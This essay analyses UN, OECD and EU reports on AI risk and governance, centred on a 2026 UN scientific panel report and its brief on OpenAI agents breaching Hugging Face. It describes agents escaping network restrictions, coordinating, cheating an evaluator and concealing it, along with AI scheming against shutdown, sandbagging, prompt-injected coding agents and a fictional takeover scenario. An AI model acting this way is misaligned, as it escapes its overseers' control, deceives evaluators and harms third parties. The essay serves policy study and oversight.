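The Panel calls its analysis "balanced", which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The OECD listed ten benefits and ten risks, but the Panel's definition concerns how its members treat evidence, so its report does not need equal numbers of each.

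The Panel reports both positive and negative results from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and students with an AI tutor that gave only hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while those who had used the tutor largely avoided this problem.

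Much of the other evidence is weaker. The climate panel has a fixed scale for showing this, but the AI Panel uses only ordinary words such as "early", "mixed" and "reportedly". Its executive summary also uses "may" for two very different kinds of uncertainty. AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, which is a measured result, while poor risk management "may lead to" catastrophe, a future outcome that nobody can measure.

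The speed of the work also shows in some details. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. These differences don't change any conclusion, but a minister who reads only the summary could easily repeat an American statistic as a global one.

The Panel is more careful about what it doesn't know. It gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

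- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state actors misuse chemistry and biology
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals
- the effects of the global supply chain for AI
- whether existing governance instruments work
- how individual use of AI adds up to changes in society

The examples do not include loss of control, although the Panel says elsewhere in the report that keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem. The Panel also warns that most economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so it may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live.

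### The main findings and their basis

**AI capabilities are improving quickly.** The executive summary's doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks comes from METR's measurements. A chart in the report puts it at 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024. It also shows an index of roughly 40 other tests, on which the best systems have gained 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1.

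Over three years, one-hour tasks would grow to about 35 hours if task length doubled every seven months, and to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, if it doubled every four. The Panel expected agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon" if the trend continued, and less than five months later METR measured task lengths of about a working week. The executive summary does not mention that such task lengths are usually based on a success rate of only 50%.

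**A few countries have most of the computing power.** The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15% and all other countries together have 10%. These figures exclude smaller machines and any large clusters that governments or companies keep secret. The Panel overlooks this in a chart caption, which refers to close to 75% of "global" AI computing capacity, and a journalist at the launch made the same mistake.

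Computing power is also an imperfect measure of who can build advanced AI. The report counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China produced about a third of the notable models with 15% of the listed computing power. Most other countries have small shares of both.

According to the Panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating. It cites the laboratory tests in which AI systems schemed to avoid a shutdown, as well as research suggesting that models can deliberately do worse on a test.

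The lack of a guarantee is a fairly weak finding by itself. A bank can't guarantee that its cashiers will never steal, but it knows roughly how often they do and can plan for it. The Panel gives no comparable rate for AI agents. Its most striking number is that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, the highest rate in the study. Because people had tricked these agents, the result is evidence of poor security more than of agents with goals of their own.

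**The Panel warns that catastrophic outcomes are possible** because of the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks. It says that unskilled people could use AI for malicious purposes, from fraud to biotechnology, and that highly autonomous systems could escape control because reliable methods for retaining it are lacking. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's statement for the press release that science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users".

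Many measurements support the capability side of the gap. The evidence for the other side is mostly the absence of good methods, and the Panel has no measure of how fast those methods are improving. The warning is therefore a reasonable judgement about two trends, though nobody has measured the second one well.

Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and called the result the minimum that all of them accept. This slightly overstates their agreement, since the report's disclaimer allows members to reject individual points. Still, her account suggests that the Panel kept its warnings despite a fair amount of resistance. In August 2024, before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) feared that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute what it said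 about AI risks, but the July report does not support that concern.

### How the Panel treats the future

One page of the report describes possible trajectories for AI. In the short term, the Panel expects larger models, wider use of models that reason, and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robots, and "world models", which learn how the world works by interacting with it and can simulate what might happen next. In the long term, it expects agents that organise and improve themselves. Shortages of energy and good data could slow these developments.

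The page is hard to use for planning because it gives no dates, so a government can't tell whether "long-term" means 2030 or 2050. It also gives only one order of events. The Panel says that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. If they are right, the last stage could begin before the middle one is complete.

Bengio described three possible futures to journalists: a plateau, a continuation of the current exponential trend, and an acceleration in which each generation of AI helps to design the next. He saw no evidence for a plateau but didn't rule one out, and said that decisions should hold up in all three cases. The report would have been more useful if it had included these futures, which are close to the OECD's scenarios.

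The chapter on the economy covers conflicting projections of AI's effects. Cautious studies estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Others project that GDP will be 5–7% higher, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel compares these projections with a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, in which the median forecast for the United States in 2030 is 1.2% a year.

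The 1.2% figure is somewhat ambiguous. In the text, it is AI's contribution to total factor productivity, while in a footnote it is total factor productivity growth, which would include growth unrelated to AI. The experts were more optimistic than the OECD's fast case for the G7 if the text is right, but they may have expected quite little from AI if the footnote is.

The same footnote explains why the experts disagreed. The survey asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress, so the researchers could split the total variance in two:

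total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, experts expect average growth of 1% in the slow case and 2% in the fast one, and their answers within each case have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The variance within scenarios is 1.5² = 2.25, and the variance between them is 0.5² = 0.25. Knowing how fast AI will progress would then remove only a tenth of the disagreement, as measured by total variance.

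In the real survey, too, most of the disagreement was within scenarios, with experts differing mainly on how the economy would absorb AI. At the launch, Bengio said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they expect AI to develop differently, but the Panel's own footnote suggests otherwise for this survey. A government that wants better economic forecasts should therefore study how firms and workers adapt, not just wait for better forecasts of AI itself.

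### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to decide how to regulate AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma" and cites the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is Bengio. For example, Bengio said that labour-market studies take one or two years, during which AI keeps improving, so economists always publish results about older systems.

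Acting early can also be a mistake. The Panel notes that a ban on all generative AI for children would take away useful educational and medical applications, for example. Whether to wait depends on how much harm becomes impossible to prevent in the meantime. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm it would do, C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, and k the share of the harm that waiting makes unavoidable. If waiting reveals whether the danger is real, a government should act now when

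p × (kH + C) > C

A government might face a 10% chance of €1 billion in harm that it could prevent by spending €50 million now. If waiting for evidence would make 10% of the harm unavoidable, the expected cost of waiting is €15 million. If waiting would make 60% unavoidable, the expected cost is €65 million, and the government should act before the evidence arrives. The two options have the same expected cost when waiting would make 45% of the harm unavoidable.

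The value of k varies widely between decisions, and the case for acting early is much stronger for irreversible ones. A government can amend a poor rule on chatbots in schools next year, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back if someone later finds that the model helps people write malicious software. The Panel makes this point about open models, though it also thinks they do much good in poorer countries.

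The formula also assumes that waiting produces good evidence, which is doubtful for AI. Some of the problems the Panel identifies should become easier to solve with time and money. For example, researchers can write harder tests and keep the questions secret so that models can't memorise the answers. Other problems may get worse. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do, so a reassuring result from 2028 could be less reliable than one from 2024. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to share.

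The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests of AI carrying out tasks in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Monitoring shortens the delay but detects harm only after it has begun. It works well for frequent, small harms and badly for rare disasters.

### The September brief on the Hugging Face breach

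New evidence about control emerged ten days after the report came out. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). This entry in the OECD's monitor classes the event as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard, where harm is only possible. Its AI-written summary describes a single agent, but METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

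The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the UN's annual meetings. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, communicated when they should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

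According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but the company found no sign of changes to its public models. At that point it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. The title's term "risk factors" seems right because people eventually stopped the agents.

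The probability that all three conditions occur together is

P(goal) × P(capability, given the goal) × P(permissive environment, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent adopts a misaligned goal in 10% of long tasks, is capable enough to pursue it half the time, and then finds a gap in its restrictions 2% of the time. The combined probability is 0.1%. If a better model is capable enough 90% of the time and then finds a gap 20% of the time, the probability rises to 1.8%, or 18 times as high, even though its goals are no worse. This is why the Panel worries about capability even where developers have not made alignment worse, and why it is little reassured that people stopped this incident.

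The brief separates what happened from what might happen:

| Observed in 2026 | The Panel's interpretation | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got past restrictions and entered two companies' systems | Greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes | How likely a severe loss of control is |
| Agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | Training can lead to goals that developers did not intend | When it might happen |
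| People stopped the activity | This does not prove that people can control more capable agents | Whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them |

The Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a reason to expect safety. Its press release is less carefully worded in places. There, the Panel writes that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one breach.

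The July incident showed that AI agents can pursue unauthorised goals outside laboratory demonstrations. But one incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. If a company observes one such event in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number per year runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. The 700 agents are much closer to one observation than to 700, because they came from the same company and influenced each other.

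One incident is also weak evidence about causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Saxe, an outside expert, told Scientific American he thought better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. METR's investigation could not settle the matter because it covered a specific set of questions and was not a full search for root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

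The agents were also working on cybersecurity tasks, so attacking computer systems was close to what OpenAI was training and testing them to do. An agent that books business trips would have less skill and less reason to break into another company. The Panel can answer the charge that it is generalising from one case, because Bengio points to other observations of misaligned goals. OpenAI also calls the breach the "most severe" activity of its kind it has identified, which implies there were others.

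The Panel describes how other risky industries manage safety but makes no recommendations. Airlines report incidents to a shared system, outsiders inspect nuclear plants, and security engineers use several layers of protection in case one fails. Shared reporting seems the most useful of these for AI, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It would also provide the counts needed to estimate how often AI failures happen.

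### Who is responsible for AI

The report's definition of AI has drawn criticism for leaving people out. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this definition with two from the OECD and one from the EU's AI Act.

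| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | A matter of design |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | A property of the system |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | A matter of design |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | A property of the system |

Salvaggio argues that the Panel treats AI as a "system from nowhere". If a chatbot flatters vulnerable users, he wants readers to ask who trained it to do so and who profits. A definition of AI that leaves out its developers makes those questions easier to forget, and governments with no AI researchers of their own may adopt the Panel's wording.

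Parts of the report support him. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. This wording presents the result of a business decision as a flaw in the chatbots' character. Chatbots flatter people because companies trained them on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The report also has very little about the people who label training data. The Panel mentions a shortage of human-labelled data and lists annotation among the supply-chain topics that need more research.

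Other passages contradict the claim that the people responsible are effectively absent. The Panel writes that private firms decide about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", says that education about AI can't replace developers' responsibility, and wants legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. It also names the companies that dominate the supply chain. Salvaggio quotes the Panel's statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm but treats it as an exception, although it is one of at least half a dozen such passages.

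He also overstates slightly when he says the report mentions copyright only as an obstacle to developing AI, because the Panel lists the future of copyright law among its open questions. Bengio told journalists at the launch that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

The criticism is therefore justified for the definition and some of the wording, but not for the report as a whole. The definition may matter less than Salvaggio fears. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention people in its definition of an AI system either, but it places duties on providers and users of AI in separate articles.

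A better reason to change the July definition is that it leaves out objectives. Training can give a system goals that nobody chose, which is a good argument against the OECD's old phrase "human-defined". But the September brief is about such goals, and the July definition doesn't cover them. One sentence that restored "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that people design, train and deploy the systems would fix both problems.

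Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar criticism of the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of security and oversight as a puzzle about the model. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate options and enforce few rules.

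Much of this dispute is about words. When a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, AI researchers call it reward hacking, a form of misalignment. Tucker and colleagues describe nearly the same mechanism and call it corporate misbehaviour. Both descriptions can be true, and the Panel uses both. The Panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the breach. Its brief also notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices".

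Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case when they show that the Panel doesn't follow this note. The brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. In July the Panel had itself warned that researchers need to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The break-in happened regardless of what the agents' messages meant, but claims about sacrifice assume that those messages give the agents' real reasons.

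Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which doesn't require anyone to settle the dispute over catastrophic risk. The Panel sees difficulties with causation, the standard of reasonable care and losses too large for one company to pay. Liability is good at making companies spend more on security, but it applies after the harm is done and is of little use if the damage exceeds what the company owns. The two approaches also support each other, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent will ask what the developer could have foreseen, and a UN brief on how training can produce such behaviour makes it much harder to plead ignorance.

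The Panel's independence has also come under scrutiny. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. This brief does not give OpenAI the gentle treatment such donors might have wanted, although Salvaggio would reply that warnings about powerful AI also advertise the technology.

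The Panel's website lists only two publications, the July report and the September brief. Possible subjects for further briefs include the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. That gives members much longer than a month and a half to correct the definition and agree on a scale for their confidence in each finding.

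## How much weight the reports give to catastrophe

Critics who worry about extreme risks often complain that intergovernmental bodies write about the benefits of AI and the gaps in its regulation but pass over possible disasters. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as covering a disaster. Describing what a disaster would do to people and estimating how likely it is take more work than listing it as a danger, but a government needs both to decide what to prepare for.

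The table compares seven publications by the OECD, EU institutions and the UN on these points. For outside comparison, the last row covers the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written at a Brussels think tank for policymakers.

| Publication | Time horizon | Loss of control or mass-casualty misuse | Consequences described | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Expert Group, 2024 | Medium to long term | Only as part of misalignment | In a phrase | No |
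| OECD capability scenarios, 2026 | 2030 | Superintelligence, as a level of ability | No | No |
| EESC scenarios for work | 2035 | Hostile use by states, short of mass casualties | For jobs and trust | No |
| European Commission scenario sprint | 2040 | A serious accident, and AI networks that partly govern themselves | Mainly for Europe's position | No |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 | 18 months in its survey | A survey item and an example in a list | Not in its chapter on risks | No |
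| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Mostly evidence to date | Both | Briefly | No |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 | The 2026 breach and what could follow | Loss of control | In part | No |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | 2032, with an epilogue to 2196 | Both | In detail | No |

Most of these publications mention catastrophe in some form, but few describe it, so the complaint that they ignore it is partly right. They also don't give probabilities, a weakness of the whole genre that the think tank's work shares. The OECD paid Hypermind to estimate probabilities for some of its risks, but in a separate exercise.

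On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the failure of safeguards to keep up with capabilities its central warning. Yet only one of the eight headline findings in the Panel's July report is about AI agents, the subject under which it discusses loss of control. Three others are about how few actors build advanced AI and how unevenly countries benefit from it or influence it. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the Panel is preoccupied with catastrophe, depending on whether they read the press release or the contents page.

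The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in detail why control might fail, for instance because a model can hide its aims from testers. The Panel says little about the results of such a failure, beyond noting that agents can "cause loss and harm" when nobody identifiable is supervising them. A health ministry could not learn from this what a loss of control would look like in a hospital.

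### The Advisory Body's three gaps

The 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI is the clearest example of treating AI's future as a governance problem. It starts from a "global governance deficit", which it divides into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, the Advisory Body looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
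- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. The 118 include 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none in the Western group.

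This count depends heavily on which initiatives are included. Leaving out the G7 statement, which only G7 members could join, would still give 118, because all seven countries also took part in the other six initiatives. But if the sample included the AI resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in March 2024, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative. The Advisory Body states openly that it excluded UN texts, but as a UN body it had an obvious interest in showing that other initiatives leave out most of the world.

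The coordination gap is the risk that separate initiatives will produce incompatible rules. International standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, without agreeing on what "fairness", "safety" or "transparency" means. The UN has the same problem internally. The Advisory Body found 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, most binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none binding. Each UN agency deals mainly with one kind of ministry, such as education or telecommunications, so none covers the whole subject.

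Implementation gaps arise when nobody follows up on commitments made by governments and companies, or when countries lack the means to act. The Advisory Body estimated that building AI capacity in the countries left behind would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. For comparison, one UN development fund had financed only one project, worth $250,000, through the digital transformation stream it opened in 2023.

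These gaps are relevant to catastrophe. The Advisory Body argued that rules have to cover the whole world to prevent arms races and a "race to the bottom" on safety. It added in a footnote that red lines would be enforceable only with global support and monitoring.

But the number of excluded countries is a poor guide to that danger. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, and China is not among the seven countries that joined everything. An agreement on the most advanced systems would gain more from China's full participation than from the signatures of a hundred countries that build no such systems. Those hundred countries matter more if the aim is to share AI's benefits. For preventing misuse, the importance of wide participation falls between these two cases, since a criminal group can download an open model almost anywhere.

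The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI lists 21 categories of risk, grouped by who or what is vulnerable. The list includes "underuse of AI" but not loss of control over AI systems. Chemical, biological and nuclear dangers come last among the examples under physical and mental health, which begin with nudging and loneliness.

The Advisory Body meant its list only as an illustration and called a comprehensive one "a fool's errand". Still, a method that begins by asking who is vulnerable works best for harms that fall unevenly, and is less useful for harms that would affect nearly everyone.

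### A catastrophe described in full

Özcan and colleagues developed five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. In one, progress reaches a plateau. In the others, a few companies dominate, governments negotiate limits, the United States and China race, or AI takes over its own development. Each scenario has two endings.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents all ten endings. In "Loss of control", AI systems that only pretend to share human goals run most organisations by 2030, and people mainly approve their recommendations. In early 2032, small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AI systems, whose own goals conflict, then negotiate a compromise and build a common successor to carry it out. People live on in comfortable enclaves they may not leave, and by 2196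 only 220 million remain.

"Hot war" describes a conflict that escalates without any AI disobeying its instructions. After a Chinese landing in Taiwan, largely automated command systems on both sides retaliate within seconds. China strikes American data centres, and the United States warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

In the third disaster, a near miss, terrorists use an open model without safeguards to design a virus and find a laboratory that makes DNA without screening its orders. Intelligence agencies notice in time to cancel flights, and only a few travellers die.

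A detailed story tends to feel more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. "Loss of control" has at least that many steps, and several look far less likely than 80%. A government that judged the danger by how vivid the ending is would be making a mistake.

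The steps in a scenario are more useful to an official than the phrase "catastrophic outcomes", because they include weaknesses that governments can fix now. Examples are a laboratory that doesn't screen its orders and a command system that retaliates before anyone has reviewed the attack. Fixing either would help even if the rest of the scenario is wrong.

### Why the official reports stop short

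The most convincing explanation is what each body asked its authors to write about. The OECD's capability paper describes superintelligence only as a score above 5 on most of its scales. Its two lead authors, Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, also contributed as individuals to the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, which thanks them without implying that they endorse the result. So they had seen what a description of catastrophe could look like, but they kept their own paper to its subject, which was what AI can do.

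Daan Juijn is an even better example because he helped write both kinds of scenario. He co-wrote the five scenarios and *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story from June 2026 about a Commission official who can't get her bosses to take AI seriously. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the authors acknowledge the dangers of bioweapons and loss of control but deliberately wrote only about European sovereignty. They argue that Europe must preserve its ability to act before it can do anything else. That is a reasonable order for industrial policy, but an outbreak could start before Europe has finished building its data centres. Their choice also shows that readers can infer little about an author's beliefs from a scenario that leaves out catastrophe.

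A body's mandate also limits which catastrophes it can consider. The Scientific Panel may not assess military AI, so it could not have written "Hot war". The Advisory Body had no such limit, and its 2024 report went further on war than the Panel is allowed to go. The Advisory Body wanted states to ban AI that selects and attacks targets by itself, and supported the call to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

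Short time horizons are a weaker explanation for why the reports do not describe the victims of a disaster. The EESC and the Commission's scenario sprint looked much further ahead than the Advisory Body's survey, and they did not describe victims either.

The two UN bodies published under nearly the same disclaimer, so the need for agreement can't explain the difference between them. The choice of experts is a more plausible explanation, since Bengio had led an international report on AI safety before he became the Panel's co-chair. But the later report could also draw on two more years of evidence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of that evidence. The OECD's Expert Group also had specialists in catastrophic risk, yet its report did not list loss of control separately.

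The priorities of poorer countries are the explanation most open to misuse, because there is little sign that these countries want less attention to disasters, even if they may well want more attention to benefits. Governments without AI companies do ask for computing power, training and a say in decisions. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the major initiatives neglect these subjects, but they also neglect a serious danger, the use of AI in armed conflict. In the body's survey, respondents from outside the West worried more about autonomous AI than Western respondents did.

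### Documented harms and planning before proof

The best defence of the official reports is that they deal with people already suffering. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites several deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. A report devoted mostly to a hypothetical takeover would have less room for these cases, which governments can act on today.

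The Advisory Body was right to count "missed uses", meaning exclusion from AI's benefits, as a harm. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes and saved thousands from preventable blindness. Where nobody offers such screening, some people go blind who could have kept their sight. This harm is as real as the harm done by a faulty AI system, though no one will record it as caused by AI.

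The eye-screening programme is a weaker argument against planning for catastrophe than it seems. It relies on AI for one narrow medical task and on existing clinics for follow-up care, whereas agents that might escape control are general systems that act on their own. A government can pay for more screening and restrict dangerous agents in the same year with little conflict between the two policies. The two goals conflict more over general-purpose models, which poorer countries also want to use, and over the time of officials who have to follow both subjects.

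Documentation is also a biased way to set priorities. A disaster without precedent has no victims to count, so it will always rank last on the evidence until it happens. Waiting then works only if the warning comes early enough. If a precaution takes L years to put in place and the first clear sign of danger comes W years before the harm, a government has to start at least

L − W

years before it sees that sign. Suppose that a law on screening DNA orders takes three years to negotiate and enforce, and that intelligence agencies would learn of a plot six months in advance. The government would have to begin two and a half years before anybody had evidence of a plot.

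In the think tank's near-miss scenario, governments expand wastewater monitoring, speed up vaccine development and require disinfection systems in public buildings, all after the attack. These measures would also help against a natural epidemic, so a health ministry could justify them without believing in the scenario. Many precautions against loss of control have no such additional use. For example, delaying the release of a powerful model costs its developer money and deprives users of its benefits, so a government would want some idea of how likely loss of control is before requiring a delay.

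The Panel comes close to accepting the need to plan ahead. It is not supposed to prescribe policy, but it writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action". It wants governments to prepare with the operators of critical infrastructure, make human oversight measurable, and develop standards while companies are still introducing agents. It does not describe the emergencies that those operators should rehearse.

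### A proposal for an EU preparedness report

The most developed proposal for such planning in Europe comes from outside the institutions. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, written by researchers at RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities, argues that the president of the European Commission should commission an AGI Preparedness Report. RAND Europe published the paper in December 2025, and the authors reissued it in May 2026. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

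The proposal does not depend on that forecast being right. The researchers reviewed about 300 sources for limits on computing power, data or algorithms that would make AGI implausible in the near future, and concluded that it was plausible enough to plan for. They then judged Europe's readiness by how well its governments follow the most advanced AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and whether its policies would hold up. They found Europe poorly prepared, with models 6 to 12 months behind the best and only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

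European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. If the Commission believed that, it is odd that none of its foresight studies examined the consequences in depth.

The researchers recommend a report instead of a list of measures, with Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as the model. The new report would address how Europe can profit from AGI and remain sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how Europe can support international stability and security. Loss of control would presumably come under the last of these.

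This is a good idea because an official request from the president would give somebody in Brussels the mandate that the existing exercises lacked. But the Draghi report was about competitiveness, and a successor could easily devote most of its pages to data centres and talent, as *Europe 2031* did. The Commission could prevent this by asking explicitly what each EU institution would do if an AI system caused a cross-border emergency, and who would have the authority to order a shutdown.

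### A change at the UN

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the new Scientific Panel with the message "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", according to SpaceDaily. Five months later, the Panel published evidence that gave more grounds for fear. Its report came out ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the warning about catastrophe was not a reaction to the breach.

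The September brief went further. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" because a local failure could spread across borders. This is a loaded term at the UN, where it usually refers to threats to peace that states have agreed to confront together. The Advisory Body's chapter on risks said nothing comparable about loss of control.

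The OECD and EU publications of 2026 do not show the same change. In February the OECD accepted that superintelligence was plausible by 2030 but did not discuss its consequences. The Commission's study in May concentrated on competitiveness and a European path for AI, and the European Parliament's researchers wrote in July about jobs and open science. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OECD paper and the Commission's study are both based on work from 2025. A publication either body started after the breach would be a better test.

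Even at the UN, the Panel that replaced the Advisory Body had different members and a different task, so its new emphasis is weaker evidence of a change of mind than a revised report by the same people would be. At least one former member of the Advisory Body, Virginia Dignum, has criticized that emphasis.

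## What the reports changed in international policy

When a government decision resembles an earlier report, the report may have caused it, or both may have drawn on an idea that was already popular. If the people who made the decision saw the report or a draft, they could have used it. If the decision repeats an unusual phrase from the report, somebody probably copied it. But if governments were already planning something similar, they would probably have gone ahead without the report.

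It is hard to judge how much a report contributed to a policy that followed it. Suppose governments had a 60% chance of creating a UN panel on AI without any report that recommended one, and a 90% chance with it. The report would then deserve about a third of the credit (0.3 / 0.9), even if the panel matched its recommendation exactly. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but giving the report full credit assumes that governments had no chance of creating the panel without it.

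A report can lead governments to create a new institution, adopt a shared vocabulary or change the rules for AI developers. Creating a UN panel doesn't oblige any AI company to do anything, although people often confuse new institutions with new rules.

### Three days between the report and the Compact

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in its final report, published on 19 September 2024. On 22 September, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised both. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the scientific panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation.

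The United Nations adopted the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) three days after the Advisory Body's final report, far too soon for 193 governments to have negotiated anything in response. The Compact's first draft, dated 1 April, more than five months before the final report, already included plans for a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a fund and a new office in the UN Secretariat. Any influence on these plans must have come from the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, or from conversations while its members were still working.

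The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* lists functions that need to be performed but deliberately does not propose institutions to perform them. The first function is to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI", through an expert process similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The table follows four of the report's ideas through the drafts of the Global Digital Compact.

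| | Interim report, December 2023 | 1 April 2024 | 15 May | 26 June | Adopted 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts report | "Say every six months" | Every six months | No frequency | Every year | No frequency |
| Scientific aim | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Understanding | Understanding |
| Forum | A body to harmonise policies | Annual dialogue | Annual contact group of government experts | Annual dialogue | Dialogue |
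| Money | A mechanism for sharing resources | Fund of $100 million | Fund of $100 million | Fund, no amount | Voluntary financing options |

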